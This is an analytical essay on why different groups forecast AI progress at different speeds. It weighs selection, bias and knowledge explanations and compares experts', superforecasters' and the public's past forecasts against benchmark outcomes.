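In a survey of the public that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), respondents estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100, and their answers showed anchoring. According to Bouchard, people who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others saw the odds of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, smaller by a factor of 750,000.

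The format and the examples changed together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed, though both could matter. It also isn't obvious that either answer reflects a respondent's real belief. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% or 5% because those look like small percentages, then one in several million after reading about lightning.

The question was about extinction, so the result isn't direct evidence about timelines. Very unlikely events are also especially hard to put a number on, and wording is very unlikely to change a forecast of driverless taxis by a factor of 750,000. But the result does show that changing a survey's answer box can make the public look alarmed or complacent. If the same change shifted the public's and experts' answers by different amounts, it could even reverse the order of the two groups.

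Wording affects experts' forecasts too. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for a paper published in 2024, and their median estimate was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the median was 69 years later. An occupation may involve more than a list of tasks, but few people would have predicted such a large difference. It is far larger than most gaps between groups in this section, so comparing one group's date for "tasks" with another's date for "occupations" would be useless.

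### Do people who work on AGI give earlier dates?

Researchers who work specifically on AGI have given earlier dates than other AI researchers. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, examined publicly stated predictions of human-level AI that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had collected. For predictions made since 2000, the AGI researchers' median date was 18 years earlier than that of other AI researchers. About 85% of the AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than the median AI researcher did.

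The groups are small: AI Impacts counted 13 predictions from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else, so 85% of the AGI researchers is about 11 people. A colleague of Grace's sorted the predictors into groups quickly, partly from his own knowledge of them, and he probably already knew some of their dates. The collection also includes only people who chose to predict publicly, and Grace found that such people give earlier dates than those who answer surveys. The order of the groups fits the idea that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, but it also fits several other explanations.

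In an earlier analysis of the same collection, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which would be strong evidence against informed optimism. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a misread spreadsheet. The spreadsheet had a column for how each person had reached a prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry, but no column for whether the person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have treated the 62 predictions labeled "expert authority" as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'.

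As a result, several people were in both groups. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each counted as an expert on one occasion and a non-expert on another, depending on whether they had given reasons. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong supplied new figures:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
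| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

When people are sorted into the right groups, those furthest from the subject do give the latest dates. But the futurists, many of whom had presumably never built an AI system, gave earlier dates than most AI researchers. If technical knowledge led people to give earlier dates, the futurists' dates should have been only the third earliest.

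Metaculus shows a similar pattern today. According to 80,000 Hours, its users gave a median date of 2033 for AGI in February 2026, two years later than their median a year before. A few months afterwards, LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. The definitions differ substantially. Metaculus requires general robotic abilities, which should make its date later, while LEAP's date depends on when most panellists agree that AGI exists. Even so, Metaculus's users, who are mostly keen amateurs, gave a date 17 years earlier than LEAP's panel of professionals. Interest in AGI seems to be associated with early dates at least as reliably as expertise in AI is.

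### Do different kinds of expert disagree?

LEAP found little sign that people who work in the AI industry forecast faster progress than economists do. The institute compared every pair of LEAP's four types of expert, six pairs in all, on the 68 forecasts described earlier. Only 32 of those 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

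This doesn't prove that the four types agree, because the groups are much smaller than those in the comparison with the public. With 76 people in each group, the difference between two types is significant only if Cliff's delta is at least about 0.18, which is larger than the average gap of 0.16 between experts and the public.

But gaps of that size can't be common between types of expert. If every pair differed by 0.16, about two in five comparisons would have been significant, but only one in thirteen was. LEAP could have missed a smaller but consistent difference, such as industry staff expecting slightly faster progress than economists on nearly every question.

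It could also have missed differences within a type. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The heads of leading labs have publicly forecast much faster progress than LEAP's median expert expects, and a sample of 20 provides little evidence of whether their staff agree with them.

### Superforecasters have moved closer to experts

Superforecasters are the most useful group for testing whether knowledge leads to earlier dates, because their forecasting skill is unrelated to AI. In LEAP's first three waves, their answers were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' on 69% of the 68 forecasts. They expected less progress than the experts did on 26% and more on 4%.

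The median superforecaster expected driverless cars to make 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 12% for the public and 20% for experts. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with 25% for experts and 15% for the public, so general caution about AI can't explain both forecasts.

The gap had looked wider in 2022. In a summary of the XPT written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Rose Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave AGI by 2030 a probability of 1%, experts of all kinds 3%, and AI specialists 9%. These figures fit a simple rule that groups who know more about AI expect it sooner, but only five AI specialists answered, so replacing one or two of them could have changed the pattern completely.

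METR and the institute ran a pilot survey that helps show what such groups disagree about. It compared 10 superforecasters with 8 experts, who had done technical research on AI or had experience forecasting its progress. It asked how likely AI was to advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The measure was "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in the methods. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

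Respondents then gave forecasts on the assumption that tests had shown AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Most of the disagreement about acceleration therefore seems to have been about whether AI would become that capable in time.

The groups disagreed far more about the consequences than about the timelines. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Telling respondents to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close this gap. With 18 participants, some of whom differed by several orders of magnitude, the exact medians mean little, but the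 gap is wide enough to take seriously.

Since then, superforecasters have moved towards expecting faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found that their average rating of AI's importance by 2040 rose by 0.39 points in nine months on LEAP's scale, where electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the public's by 0.07. These changes roughly halved the gap between superforecasters and experts, from 0.36 points to 0.17.

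On some narrower questions, superforecasters now give the earliest dates. In LEAP's fifth wave, their median year for AI to beat them on a forecasting benchmark was 2028, earlier than any other group's. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes the institute's description of them as "bullish" and argues that the full report is more nuanced than the summary. Its publisher, Good Judgment, certifies superforecasters and so has an interest in whether AI can replace them, but its criticism may still be right.

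### Which questions favour which group?

The three groups can come out in almost any order:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% | Experts |
| AI-discovered share of new drug sales, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% | Superforecasters |
| Software tasks of eight hours, 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 | Superforecasters |
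| Three very small companies worth $10 billion each | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 | Public |
| Chance of the rapid scenario by 2030 | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% | Public |

(The experts in the last row are Karger and colleagues' AI experts. The other rows come from LEAP.)

Experts tend to forecast faster progress than the public when the question is about a measurable capability or level of use several years away and respondents have seen the current figure. The public is more likely to forecast faster progress when something other than AI is the limit, such as drug trials or the speed at which an economy can change, because experts on those limits lower their forecasts. The public can also appear to expect faster progress when a survey asks for the probability of a dramatic scenario, since people who are unsure tend to spread their answers across all the options.

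Among people who already know a lot about AI, which group gives earlier dates depends more on when the survey took place and how the group formed than on how much its members know. Groups that formed around an interest in AGI, whether researchers or amateurs on Metaculus, give early dates. Superforecasters predicted slower progress than experts did in 2022. In 2025 they mostly predicted similar or slower progress, but by 2026 they predicted faster progress on some questions.

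Superforecasters on LEAP don't fall between the public and the experts in any of the table's five rows. They usually should if knowledge of AI simply brought dates forward, because the public spends less time on the surveys and the experts work on AI or its effects. The five rows are a selection, and superforecasters do fall in between on AI's importance by 2040, but the exceptions show that better-informed groups don't always give earlier dates.

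## Why might attention to AI make forecasts faster, and which reasons are biases?

People who follow AI may give earlier dates because they know more about what current systems can do, how quickly they have improved and how much companies are spending on them. This explanation doesn't require bias on either side. Someone who knows none of this has good reason to expect slow change.

### Why an uninformed person should expect a long wait

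Suppose all she knows is that researchers have been trying to build machines as capable as people since 1956, when a summer workshop gave the field its name, and that they haven't managed it yet. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from a record of past trials, turns this into a forecast. She treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and before looking at the record she regards every value of that chance as equally likely. After N years of failure, the probability of failing in all of the next n years is:

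(N + 1) / (N + n + 1)

In 2026, N is 70. The probability falls to one half when n is 71, so her median year is 2097. The rule gives success an even chance in the first year, which would have been very optimistic in 1956, so it isn't biased against early dates. Her date is late because seventy years have passed without success.

An informed person also knows about partial successes and how fast they have been coming. This can matter even when two people agree about AI's current level. Suppose that, on METR's measure of task length, AI can complete 3-hour software tasks by the end of 2026, as the median member of the public expected in LEAP's spring survey. Reaching tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, would then require 5.8 more doublings. Someone who expects a doubling every eight months, roughly the pace the public forecast for 2026, would expect AI to reach month-long tasks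 in late 2030. Someone who expects a doubling every seven years, the pace implied by the public's date for eight-hour tasks, would expect it in the late 2060s. Choosing between those rates takes knowledge that a chart doesn't show, and informed people can still get it wrong because trends sometimes stop.

Experts' forecasts have moved earlier as AI has improved. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median date in surveys of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues went from 2061 in a 2018 paper to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The review calls the shift towards earlier dates consistent, although an older survey it cites, by Müller and Bostrom, gave a 50% chance by around midcentury, which is earlier than 2061. The 14-year change is what one would expect if researchers were responding to news, and it is harder to explain by temperament alone, unless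 the field had started to attract a different sort of person.

But if our uninformed person hears that people who study AI usually end up forecasting earlier dates, she should move her own date earlier at once, without studying anything. A careful reasoner who can predict which way the evidence will move her has no reason to wait for it.

People who know little do seem to defer in this way when they can. *The role of knowledge codification in the emergence of consensus under uncertainty* (Munier and Rondé, 2001) analysed a 1994 French Delphi study, a type of survey in which a panel answers the same questionnaire more than once and sees a summary of everyone's anonymous answers between rounds. The panel forecast innovations over the next 30 years in 15 fields and rated their own knowledge of each topic. Those who said they knew little were more likely to move to the median date in the second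 round. Munier and Rondé call this "rational mimesis", because copying the group makes sense for someone who has no better information.

Many members of the public have presumably never seen the dates experts forecast, so they can't copy them. Others may have seen those dates but suspect that the field attracts unusual people.

### The people who enter the field

AI Impacts assumes that a person's timeline depends partly on what she knows about AI and partly on other things, such as her general optimism and her understanding of technological history. If people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI, experts should give earlier dates than randomly chosen people would if they learned as much about AI. Within AI, the same should be true of people who choose to work on AGI.

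How hopeful forecasters were about AI as students matters only to the extent that their forecasts rest on personal judgement. If they all calculated a date from the same data by a procedure others could check, their earlier hopes wouldn't affect the result. AI Impacts thinks AI forecasts depend heavily on judgement.

AI Impacts estimates a rough upper limit on the bias from the differences between groups in MIRI's collection of public predictions. The limit is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and everyone else. AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise could also explain these differences. The bias could also exceed the limit. If knowing about obstacles makes experts' dates later, then selection must have made them earlier by more than the whole gap.

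People who were optimistic about AI before they entered the field weren't always mistaken. Someone who went into AI in 2010 because she thought neural networks were about to start working was unusually optimistic, and she was right. If people enter the field because they have noticed something others missed, selection favours good judgement, and the public is wrong. AI Impacts itself lists an understanding of technological history among the things that affect timelines, and that understanding should help a forecaster.

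Selection can also continue long after people enter the field, because a researcher who decides that AGI is a century away has less reason to stay at a laboratory devoted to building it.

### How much could selection add?

A simple model shows how knowledge and selection combine. Let a person's forecast be:

date = T + a(1 − k) + u

T is the date that the full evidence supports. The person's knowledge, k, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and a is the number of years that complete ignorance adds to her forecast date. Her lean, u, is negative if she tends towards early dates. Leans average zero across the whole population, with a standard deviation of 15 years.

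Suppose that everyone has a score for how strongly AI attracts them, and that the people with the highest scores enter the field. Suppose also that scores and leans both follow bell curves, and that the score has a correlation of 0.3 with an early lean. This link is weak, since leans would account for only 9% of the variation in scores. If the top 20% enter, their average score is 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so their average lean is 0.3 × 15 years × 1.4, or about 6 years early. If only the top 1% enter, those averages rise to 2.67 standard deviations above the mean and about 12 years early.

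The people who stay out must lean slightly late on average, because the leans average zero across everyone. When 20% enter, the other 80% lean about a year and a half late. This is why AI Impacts claims that most of the bias should be in the selected group, which is much smaller.

Differences in knowledge add to the gap separately. If a is 20 years, someone with k = 0.1 gives a date 18 years too late and someone with k = 0.9 gives one 2 years too late, which adds 16 years. When the top 1% enter, the total gap is therefore about 28 years.

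But many other combinations produce the same 28 years. Suppose that experts' average date is 2040, the public's is 2068, and 1% of people become experts:

| Years that ignorance adds (a) | Correlation between entry and an early lean | Gap due to knowledge | Gap due to selection | Date the evidence supports (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0 | 28 years | 0 years | 2036 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 16 years | 12 years | 2050 |
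| 5 | 0.6 | 4 years | 24 years | 2063 |
| −5 | 0.8 | −4 years | 32 years | 2072 |

In the top row there is no selection, and the experts' date is slightly too late because even they don't know everything. In the bottom row, ignorance makes people too hopeful, perhaps because they haven't heard of the obstacles, and the experts' date is more than thirty years too early. A reader who knew only the two averages couldn't tell which row applied, and collecting more answers to the same survey wouldn't help.

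The model also assumes that learning leaves a person's lean untouched, which may be unfair to experts. Suppose that evidence gradually replaces temperament, so that the lean shrinks along with ignorance:

date = T + (1 − k)(a + u)

An expert with k = 0.9 would then keep only a tenth of her lean, and the 12 years would shrink to about one. So the selection argument is weaker if the evidence about AI is strong enough to make people with different starting points agree. The evidence doesn't seem that strong, since experts on LEAP disagree widely even about fairly concrete questions, such as whether AI will help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Some of them may know things that others don't, but they would probably agree more if the evidence had outweighed their temperaments.

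### Hopes and salaries

People who already lean toward fast forecasts are more likely to work in AI. The work could also make people lean that way, for instance by giving them a reason to want AI to succeed.

Wanting something can make people think it more likely, even when they have no influence over it. In an experiment in *Unrealistic Optimism about Exogenous Events*, people guessed a number. One group earned money only for close guesses. The other group's pay also depended on the number itself, and hoping for a favourable one seems to have made their guesses too optimistic.

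Real-world forecasts provide similar evidence. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, studied six Delphi studies and found that participants systematically gave higher probabilities to developments they wanted. This evidence is less conclusive than the experiment because the causation could run the other way. An engineer who thinks a technology will succeed may choose to work on it and then come to want it.

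Wishful thinking would widen the gap between experts' and the public's AI forecasts, since experts are more positive about AI's effects. But it can't explain every early forecast. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and thinks it will probably be a catastrophe isn't engaging in wishful thinking, at least not of the obvious kind. Selection better explains her forecast, because people who think a danger is close are more likely to work on it.

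Money, like hope, could make forecasts faster. A company seeking investors gains if they believe AGI is near, and a safety organisation seeking donors gains if they believe the danger is near. Employees may say what helps their employer without believing it, or they may come to believe it. Prizes for accuracy can discourage insincere forecasts, but not biased forecasts that people sincerely believe.

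People with a commercial stake in a technology aren't always optimistic about it. *The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations* combined three surveys of experts in the United States and Europe about costs in 2030. After adjusting for differences between the experts, the technologies and the surveys, it found that industry experts expected costs about 16% higher than public-sector experts did. People who build reactors may know more about what goes wrong. Insiders also see some of AI's obstacles most clearly. And some people in technology, such as those selling software that AI might replace, have a financial reason to hope that progress is slow.

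### Colleagues

People who follow AI closely tend to talk to each other. If most of someone's friends expect AGI within a decade, she will hear many arguments for that view and may tire of disagreeing.

Delphi studies suggest that experts resist this pressure better than most people. *Der Einfluss der Expertise auf das Antwortverhalten in Delphi-Studien* analysed a German study of more than 1,000 topics and found that people with more expertise were less willing to move towards the average answer. But Delphi studies keep answers anonymous to remove social pressure, so the finding may not apply to conversations with colleagues.

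Even physicists with good instruments may be swayed by what others believe. *Group Biases in Long-Term Policy Design* describes research showing that past measurements of fundamental physical constants leaned towards the values scientists accepted at the time, probably because scientists look harder for mistakes when a result seems implausible. Similarly, if everyone around an AI researcher expects a date around 2035, she might check a calculation that gives 2090 more carefully than one that gives 2035.

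People can also misjudge what their colleagues think. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computers capable of subjective experience, asked participants to predict the median probability their own group would give to such minds existing by 2040. Forecasting experts predicted 30.4% on average, which was higher than their group's actual median. If people adjust their views to match colleagues whose confidence they overestimate, a group could come to expect early dates without anyone having strong reasons to.

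Social influence has no fixed direction, since it pulls people towards whatever their circle believes. In a university department where AGI is a joke, it would produce late dates. In either case it makes a large panel less informative than it looks. If the leans of 339 experts were independent, each with a standard deviation of 15 years, their average would typically be off by only 0.8 years. If every pair of leans had a correlation of 0.3, the typical error would be:

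15 × √(0.3 + 0.7/339) ≈ 8.2 years

That is no better than the average of three or four independent people.

### Headlines

Forecasts of early AI also get more publicity, and AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. People who expect AI within a decade worry about it more than those who expect it in a century, so they write about it more, and publishers prefer alarming claims. People also like to say surprising things, though this should favour very late dates as well as very early ones.

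The way people collect predictions can also bias the results toward earlier dates. Ray Kurzweil once bet the entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation. MIRI's collection included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but not Kapor's. AI Impacts also imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and expect human-level AI in ten different decades of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 mention it. The middle date is 2050 among all ten, but it falls in the 2020s among those who mention AI.

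The real effect appears to be smaller. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, where people answer whether or not they have anything exciting to say, and very roughly estimated that the statements' median dates were less than a decade earlier. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* describes one survey that drew cautious answers. In 1973, Donald Michie asked 63 experts working in or around AI when it would match an adult human. Only 17 chose 20 years or less, 20 chose 50 years, and 26 chose more than 50. The post reasonably treats this survey as a single data point.

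Publicity that favors early predictions can mislead readers without making any forecaster biased. People who follow AI closely read far more of these predictions than anyone else. An amateur who follows AI closely and treats what she reads as a fair sample of expert opinion will end up with too early a date, even if every author she has read is sincere.

### Pressures towards late dates

Several pressures push forecasts later, and some affect experts more than the public. Considering only the reasons informed people might expect progress too soon would therefore bias the answer.

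A scientist who wrongly predicts AGI within five years may look like a crank, but if she predicts it in fifty years and it arrives in five, many others will have made the same mistake. Suppose each year her forecast is too early embarrasses her three times as much as each year it is too late. She would then minimize her expected embarrassment by stating her 75th percentile instead of her median, for the same reason that LEAP's scoring rule for percentiles works. If her beliefs matched the median expert's percentiles for AGI in LEAP's spring survey, she would say 2065 instead of 2050. In a community where late dates look foolish, the ratio would be reversed and she would say 2039.

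Anonymous surveys should reduce this pressure, but they can't remove the effect of years of hearing that sensible people don't talk about AGI. Hearing that for years may have shaped what she believes as well as what she says.

Status quo thinking also leads people to forecast late dates. Expecting slow change is reasonable for someone who has no other evidence, but it becomes a bias when she still expects it after learning facts that should have changed her forecast. This bias can look like modesty. *Overconfident Pessimism* criticises scientists who say that nobody can predict new technologies and then confidently rule out early dates. If the future is that hard to predict, both early and late dates should be more plausible. The essay recommends looking for reasons why one's view might be wrong, which is equally good advice for someone who is sure that AGI will arrive by 2030.

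The standard example of an over-cautious expert is the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. *Failures in technology forecasting* argues that the error is less surprising than it seems, because the dismissal helped to prompt the discovery. A commenter replied that this only shows how unpredictable technology is. Both have a point, but famous mistakes are poor evidence that experts are generally over-cautious, because people retell stories about experts who called something impossible just before it happened and rarely mention the many sceptics who were right.

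Experts' awareness of obstacles is harder to classify as a bias or not. Knowing that a method fails on long tasks, or that a new chip factory takes years to build, biases experts' forecasts only if they give such obstacles too much weight. They could easily do so, because they can usually describe a problem in detail but can't describe a solution nobody has found yet. However, they may overlook obstacles outside their own field, such as customers who won't change how they work.

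### Experts on other technologies

Studies of other technologies suggest that the obstacles experts overlook often matter more. *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) drew on two Delphi studies of future technologies, one German (1993) and one Austrian (1998), and found that participants who said they knew more were more optimistic. Tichy attributes this to their personal involvement and their tendency to underestimate how hard it is to implement a technology and get people to adopt it.

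A link between knowledge and optimism is by itself equally consistent with the information account. Tichy wrote only four years after the Austrian study and nine after the German one, so many of the forecasts probably couldn't be checked yet, and "too optimistic" may partly have meant more optimistic than other participants. People also rated their own knowledge, and those who overrate their expertise may also overrate their field's prospects.

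Two of his other findings are harder to explain by knowledge alone. Among people who gave themselves top ratings, those in business were more optimistic than those in academia or public administration. They were most optimistic about whether an innovation would be realised, how novel it was and whether it could lead the market. Business people may know more about companies' plans, but they also have more to gain. Optimism was also stronger for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones. If it came from better technical knowledge, it would probably be greatest for the most advanced technologies.

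Tichy still considers self-rating an acceptable way to find experts. He recommends that panels include people with different levels and kinds of knowledge, not only top specialists. Panels may also become more specialised from one round to the next. In most of the 12 fields covered by the German study of more than 1,000 topics, people with less expertise were less likely to return for the second round. If these people also tend to give later dates, as Tichy's results suggest, a panel's median date could become earlier even if nobody changes their forecast.

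It isn't clear how far Tichy's findings carry over to AI. LEAP found few differences between industry staff and economists, so if working in business makes people more optimistic about AI, the effect must be fairly small or confined to companies that LEAP barely sampled. *Delphi Critique*, a review of the Delphi method, reports considerable evidence that expert and lay opinions are indistinguishable in most cases.

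Studies of old forecasts give more direct evidence of whether predicted dates are too early or too late, and their results are mixed. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) re-examined a 1969 Delphi study, asked its contributors to review their predictions, and concluded that they had been over-optimistic. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by the end of the twentieth century. Fewer than half had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computers and communication had.

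*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. Timing errors can be measured only for events that have happened, so this comparison may leave out the most over-optimistic forecasts, those of things that never happened. The paper also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but its data couldn't explain why.

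## Whose forecasts have come closest to what happened?

Experts have predicted AI's progress on standard tests more accurately than superforecasters and the public, mainly because they underestimated it by less. A self-selected group that expected AGI soon was more accurate still in 2025. The heads of the leading AI laboratories have a worse record. Several of their boldest claims did not come true by the deadlines they gave.

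### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the 169 participants in the XPT made their forecasts between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had a known outcome. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

On AI, language models did much better than participants expected on three benchmarks. MATH is a set of competition problems for school students, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages. In July 2025, AI systems also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to these results:

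| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts gave each result two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. How much worse the superforecasters did depends on the scoring rule. If we treat each group's Olympiad figure as one forecast, the Brier scores are 0.84 for experts and 0.95 for superforecasters, a modest difference. The logarithmic penalties are 2.5 and 3.8, a larger one.

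Experts also did poorly, giving each of the four results less than a 50% chance. Large language models produced all four, so this is closer to one surprise than to four separate ones. The expert group may also have been very small, since only five AI specialists answered the tournament's question about AGI by 2030.

An earlier exercise had a similar outcome. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, where they had considered the actual scores very unlikely.

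Across all 38 questions in the XPT, however, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

The institute scored a sample of educated members of the public, who did far worse. They finished 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the tournament's 3rd percentile. This is good evidence that most people are worse at forecasting than either of the other groups. It doesn't show that the public underestimated AI progress, because the score covers every subject and penalizes errors in both directions.

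Individual participants were also less accurate than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The choice of questions favored the formulas somewhat, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median did slightly better than predicting no change, but it didn't beat continuing the trend. Over the whole set of questions, continuing the trend was more accurate than a typical expert, but this may not hold for AI questions alone.

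### Climate technology went the other way

Experts did worse on climate technology, which helps explain how they could do better on AI but no better overall. In that area, participants forecast the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove directly from the air.

| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
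| Cost of hydrogen per kilogram | $7.50 | $3.50 | $4.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

Both the experts and the superforecasters were far too hopeful, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast for air capture was 60 times the actual figure, and the superforecasters' was 32 times it.

Experts in both fields expected more progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Experts would produce this pattern if they tended to expect a lot of progress in whatever they work on, but the climate evidence comes from only two questions.

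### LEAP's early results

Most of LEAP's questions are about 2027 or later, but three of its short-term questions already have either a final result or an interim one that can only go up.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 31% | Close to experts | 27% | 40.7% |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | Not given | Not given | At least 33% |
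| METR's 80% task length, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | At least 3.1 hours |

The FrontierMath result comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, developed the benchmark, and LEAP relies on its reports to settle the question. The median expert forecast was about 10 points too low, and the median public forecast was about 14 points too low. Murphy and colleagues report that three-quarters of the experts gave a median forecast of 37.5% or less, so most were too low. But the experts' ranges were somewhat better than their medians. Their typical 75th percentile was 41.3%, just above the result, while the public's was 35%.

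Some of the experts' reasons for low forecasts seemed to draw on specialist knowledge. One mathematician on the panel doubted that language models could ever excel at complex mathematics, arguing that it requires creativity that doesn't come from patterns in language. Others pointed to a shortage of detailed human proofs to train on. Their knowledge of these obstacles doesn't seem to have helped them forecast progress accurately, at least over six months.

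LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. LEAP asked about it between 20 November and 20 December 2025, and the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute says the question will therefore resolve at 33% or more, and that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

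That may be right, but the benchmark is tiny. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. A forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Before then, the top four models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. A jump from one problem to five looks enormous as a percentage, but it is less impressive given that models had already solved three.

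The METR question is the only one of the three where the experts' and superforecasters' medians could still be right. As the Forecasting Research Institute notes, METR's result of 3 hours and 6 minutes came in May 2026, with more than seven months of the year left. The public's median was too low unless METR revises its measurements downwards. The experts' and superforecasters' medians will also be too low if the best model improves by about another 13% before the end of the year, which is very likely at anything close to the recent pace. All three groups will then have underestimated progress by similar amounts.

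The institute doesn't appear to have published accuracy scores for LEAP's panellists yet. The only evidence so far that LEAP's experts are more accurate than its public is that their forecasts were closer by 4 points on one benchmark and by 24 minutes on another.

Superforecasters' median date for AI to beat them on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions, was 2028. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were probably level with skilled human forecasters on the benchmark. "Level" means statistically indistinguishable, so AI hasn't clearly won. The post's author works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but he warns against reading too much into their recent tournament results.

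The other question is whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave this a 20% chance by 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the seven problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* describes a further release in October that included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the problems. OpenAI warned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors. A company's announcement doesn't settle the question, but if outside mathematicians accept a full solution, the 20% forecast will look much too low.

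### People who expected AGI soon

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey that tested a group expecting much faster progress than LEAP's experts do. The 421 respondents came mostly from the site's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly.

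Around the start of 2025, they forecast several measures for the end of the year:

| Measure | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
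| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

(On RE-Bench, 1 is the level that human experts set. Revenue is annualized, meaning the latest rate of sales scaled up to a year.)

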